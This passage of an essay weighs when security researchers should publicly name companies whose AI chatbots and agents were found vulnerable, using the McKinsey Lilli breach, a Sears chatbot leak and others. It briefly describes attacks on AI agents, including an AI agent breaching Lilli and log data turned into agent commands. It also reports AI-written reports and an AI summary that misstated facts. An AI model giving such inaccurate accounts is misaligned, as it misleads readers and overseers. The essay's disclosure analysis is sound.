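Naming a deployer can help people protect themselves. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes how the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found exposed databases from a Sears chatbot, which held customers' names, addresses and repair details. Through ExpressVPN, Fowler advised people to be wary of unexpected calls and messages that mention information they have given to a company. A Sears customer is more likely to follow that advice when a stranger calls about their dishwasher if they have read that Sears exposed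 the data than if they have read only that "a retailer" did.

Sometimes users can remove the danger completely. Cybersecurity researchers told Fortune (2025) that an earlier version of the browser extension from Phia, an AI shopping startup, had sent the company a snapshot of every page users visited, including bank statements and private emails. Anyone who knew the extension's name could uninstall it.

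But McKinsey's staff couldn't take back what they had typed into Lilli. McKinsey's clients had a more general reason to want the company named. According to *McKinsey AI chatbot hacked to potentially access thousands of files*, 40% of the firm's global portfolio involves helping clients adopt AI and related technologies. A client paying for that advice might reasonably ask how McKinsey secures its own AI systems.

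Other deployers do learn when a company is named, as supporters of naming argue, but mostly from the description of the mistake. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends that companies prevent agents that read logs from changing anything, give each agent its own identity, and require a person to approve major changes. A security team can do all of this without knowing which companies Tenet found.

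However, a famous name attracts attention. The coverage of McKinsey prompted Rehme, Piontek and Marx, of the consultancy Security Research Labs, to examine another large organization's AI assistant. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent* explains how a debugging feature left on in the live system exposed an administrator's password, which eventually gave the researchers access to profile data in a directory with millions of employee accounts. They didn't name the organization, but other companies can still check for the same mistake.

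The best argument for naming the deployer is that outsiders can check the claim. Because CodeWall named McKinsey, journalists could ask McKinsey what had happened, and Kiledjian could compare its answer with CodeWall's account. Readers of Rein's finding can't check it with the retailer because they don't know which retailer it was.

Finders' accounts need checking. In September 2026 the moderator of a security mailing list reluctantly approved three AI-written reports from an "automated security researcher". The reports claimed that a vendor had been notified on 9 September and hadn't responded, but they reached the list that same day. The moderator concluded in a message on Openwall (2026) that the vendor either had no time to answer or never received a notice.

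A researcher can have a claim checked without publishing the deployer's name, for example by letting a coordinator or a journalist confirm it with the company. Readers would then have to trust only that the coordinator or journalist had checked it. For Rein's report, this would have kept much of the benefit of secrecy.

The last argument for naming the deployer is that companies should face consequences for neglect. A furniture shop that can leak addresses without anyone finding out has less reason to spend money on preventing leaks. But if researchers name every deployer, including those that respond quickly, companies gain little by cooperating. McKinsey repaired the flaw within a day of the first email and was still named in the headline. CodeWall could reply that McKinsey deserved some criticism however quickly it responded, because Lilli had been running for more than two years and the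 firm's own scanners had missed the problem.

Publicly naming a company also doesn't reliably get the flaw fixed. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison reviewed a researcher's August 2025 series of public reports on flaws in AI products and found "an alarming number of cases" in which vendors had not fixed what was reported to them. These companies were vendors rather than deployers, and some might have done even less without the publicity.

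### Testing the argument against naming

The main objection to naming the deployer is that it gives attackers a target list. This objection is strong when the flaw is still open, as with the 48 organizations Tenet found, but much weaker after a repair. Publishing McKinsey's name on 9 March didn't reopen the entry points the company had closed a week earlier. It might have led attackers to look for related flaws, though, and Kiledjian thinks nine days from discovery to publication was too little time to search for those and finish a forensic review.

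Another objection is that naming punishes deployers for a vendor's mistake. If the furniture platform never checked who was asking for an order, the shop where the researcher happened to notice this is no more at fault than the platform's other customers. But this is only a reason to name the platform instead. The objection doesn't apply to a company like McKinsey, which built and ran its own agent.

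Companies may also close their reporting channels for fear of exposure. The McKinsey case gives this worry some support, because Price asked his model for organizations with public disclosure guidelines. Publishing a policy therefore made McKinsey more likely to be tested, and later named, than a firm without one. A cautious legal department might decide that not publishing a policy is safer.

There is little direct evidence that naming has this effect. Many companies try to control publication through their vulnerability disclosure policies. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* tell researchers to follow each program's rules when asking to publish. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, asks researchers not to discuss its vulnerabilities, "even resolved ones", without its consent, according to a copy of its policy on FireBounty.

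McGraw Hill's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* goes further and removes safe harbor from researchers who reveal their findings to anyone except McGraw Hill. That wording appears to cover a private warning to a platform vendor as well as a public post. A company that only wants to avoid embarrassment could restrict the use of its name and still let researchers warn others.

Finally, finders who sell security products profit from the attention. CodeWall ended its post about McKinsey with an invitation to potential customers, and Price had asked for "high-profile" targets. That may explain why CodeWall tested a famous consulting firm rather than an obscure one with worse security.

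But leaving out the name doesn't remove this incentive. Rein raised $25 million less than three months after its report on an unnamed retailer (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*). Tenet launched its business soon after publishing the Sentry attack (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Rehme and colleagues didn't name the deployer in their account, and ended it with an offer to help companies deploying AI assistants. Commercial motives are a good reason to ask finders for evidence, which is usually harder to check when they don't name the company they tested.

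Other people's mistakes can also harm a named company. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) made the incident sound worse by stating that the agent had gained access to all 46.5 million messages, which CodeWall had only listed as accessible. It then changed McKinsey's "no evidence" to a statement that no client data was compromised, which made the incident sound less serious. The AI Incident Database also has a record of the case, so people may find such accounts long after the original argument. Researchers who name a company should therefore state separately what they reached, what they read and what they kept.

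### The deployer's own duty to tell people

The researcher can choose whether to name the shop, but the shop may be legally required to tell its customers. Under the EU's data protection law, it must notify the people affected if a breach is likely to put them at high risk. Every US state has a breach notification law, but many cover only certain kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers. A leaked name and address may not be covered, so the shop may be able to follow the law without telling its American customers.

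The shop has these duties whether or not the researcher names it. If an article does name the shop, the shop still has to notify people itself, because most furniture customers don't read security blogs.

The researcher can help by telling the shop exactly which records they saw and when, because the shop may otherwise be unable to tell a careful test from a theft. Rehme and colleagues wrote that the organization they tested had fixed the problems, but did not say whether it had told its employees about them. If its logs showed that nobody else had used the flaw, it may not have needed to tell them. The employees can't judge this for themselves, because they don't know that the article is about their employer.

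Notification laws may also miss some of the damage an agent can do. Digital Health Insights observes that companies' breach plans focus on stolen data. Someone who secretly changed Lilli's instructions could have given thousands of consultants bad advice without taking any files. People who relied on that advice would need to know which system had produced it, even if no breach law required anyone to tell them.

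Before publishing, the researcher should ask whether the shop plans to notify its customers. If it does, a short delay lets customers hear from the shop first. If the shop refuses even though strangers have obtained customers' addresses, the researcher can tell the data protection authority, which can examine the logs and order the shop to notify people. Going to the authority is often a better first step than naming the shop publicly.

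### When naming is easier to defend

| Question | Naming is easier to defend if | Naming is harder to defend if |
|---|---|---|
| Has the deployer fixed the flaw? | The attack no longer works | Attackers can still use it |
| Has it had a warning? | It received the report and had time to act | It would first hear of the problem from the press |
| Did the flaw expose data? | Strangers could read customers' records | The agent only said something foolish |
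| Do users need to act? | They can change a password, remove software or watch for fraud | They can do nothing useful |
| Who caused the flaw? | The deployer chose the unsafe setting | The vendor left it no safe setting |

McKinsey meets most of the conditions for naming, although users had little to do and the publication date was rather early. The 48 organizations with the Cloudflare setup fail the most important condition, because publishing their names could have helped attackers immediately.

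These conditions can conflict. Suppose the furniture shop's administrator removed the search limit, then restored it the day the researcher wrote. If the logs show that only the researcher saw another customer's order, the researcher has little reason to name the shop. The researcher can publish the unsafe setting and name the platform, while making clear that the platform's default was safe. If the logs show that strangers collected hundreds of addresses, or the shop kept no logs, customers have much more reason to know. If the shop won't tell them, the researcher should name it and include its response.

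The hardest case is a shop that ignores every message while its agent continues to reveal customers' addresses. Naming the shop would warn customers not to order, but would also show attackers where to find a chat window that anyone can open. If the platform vendor, the national CERT and the data protection authority don't act either, the researcher can reasonably name the shop without describing the attack, and tell customers what to watch for. Another careful researcher might still withhold the name, because people who have already ordered can't remove their addresses from the shop's database.
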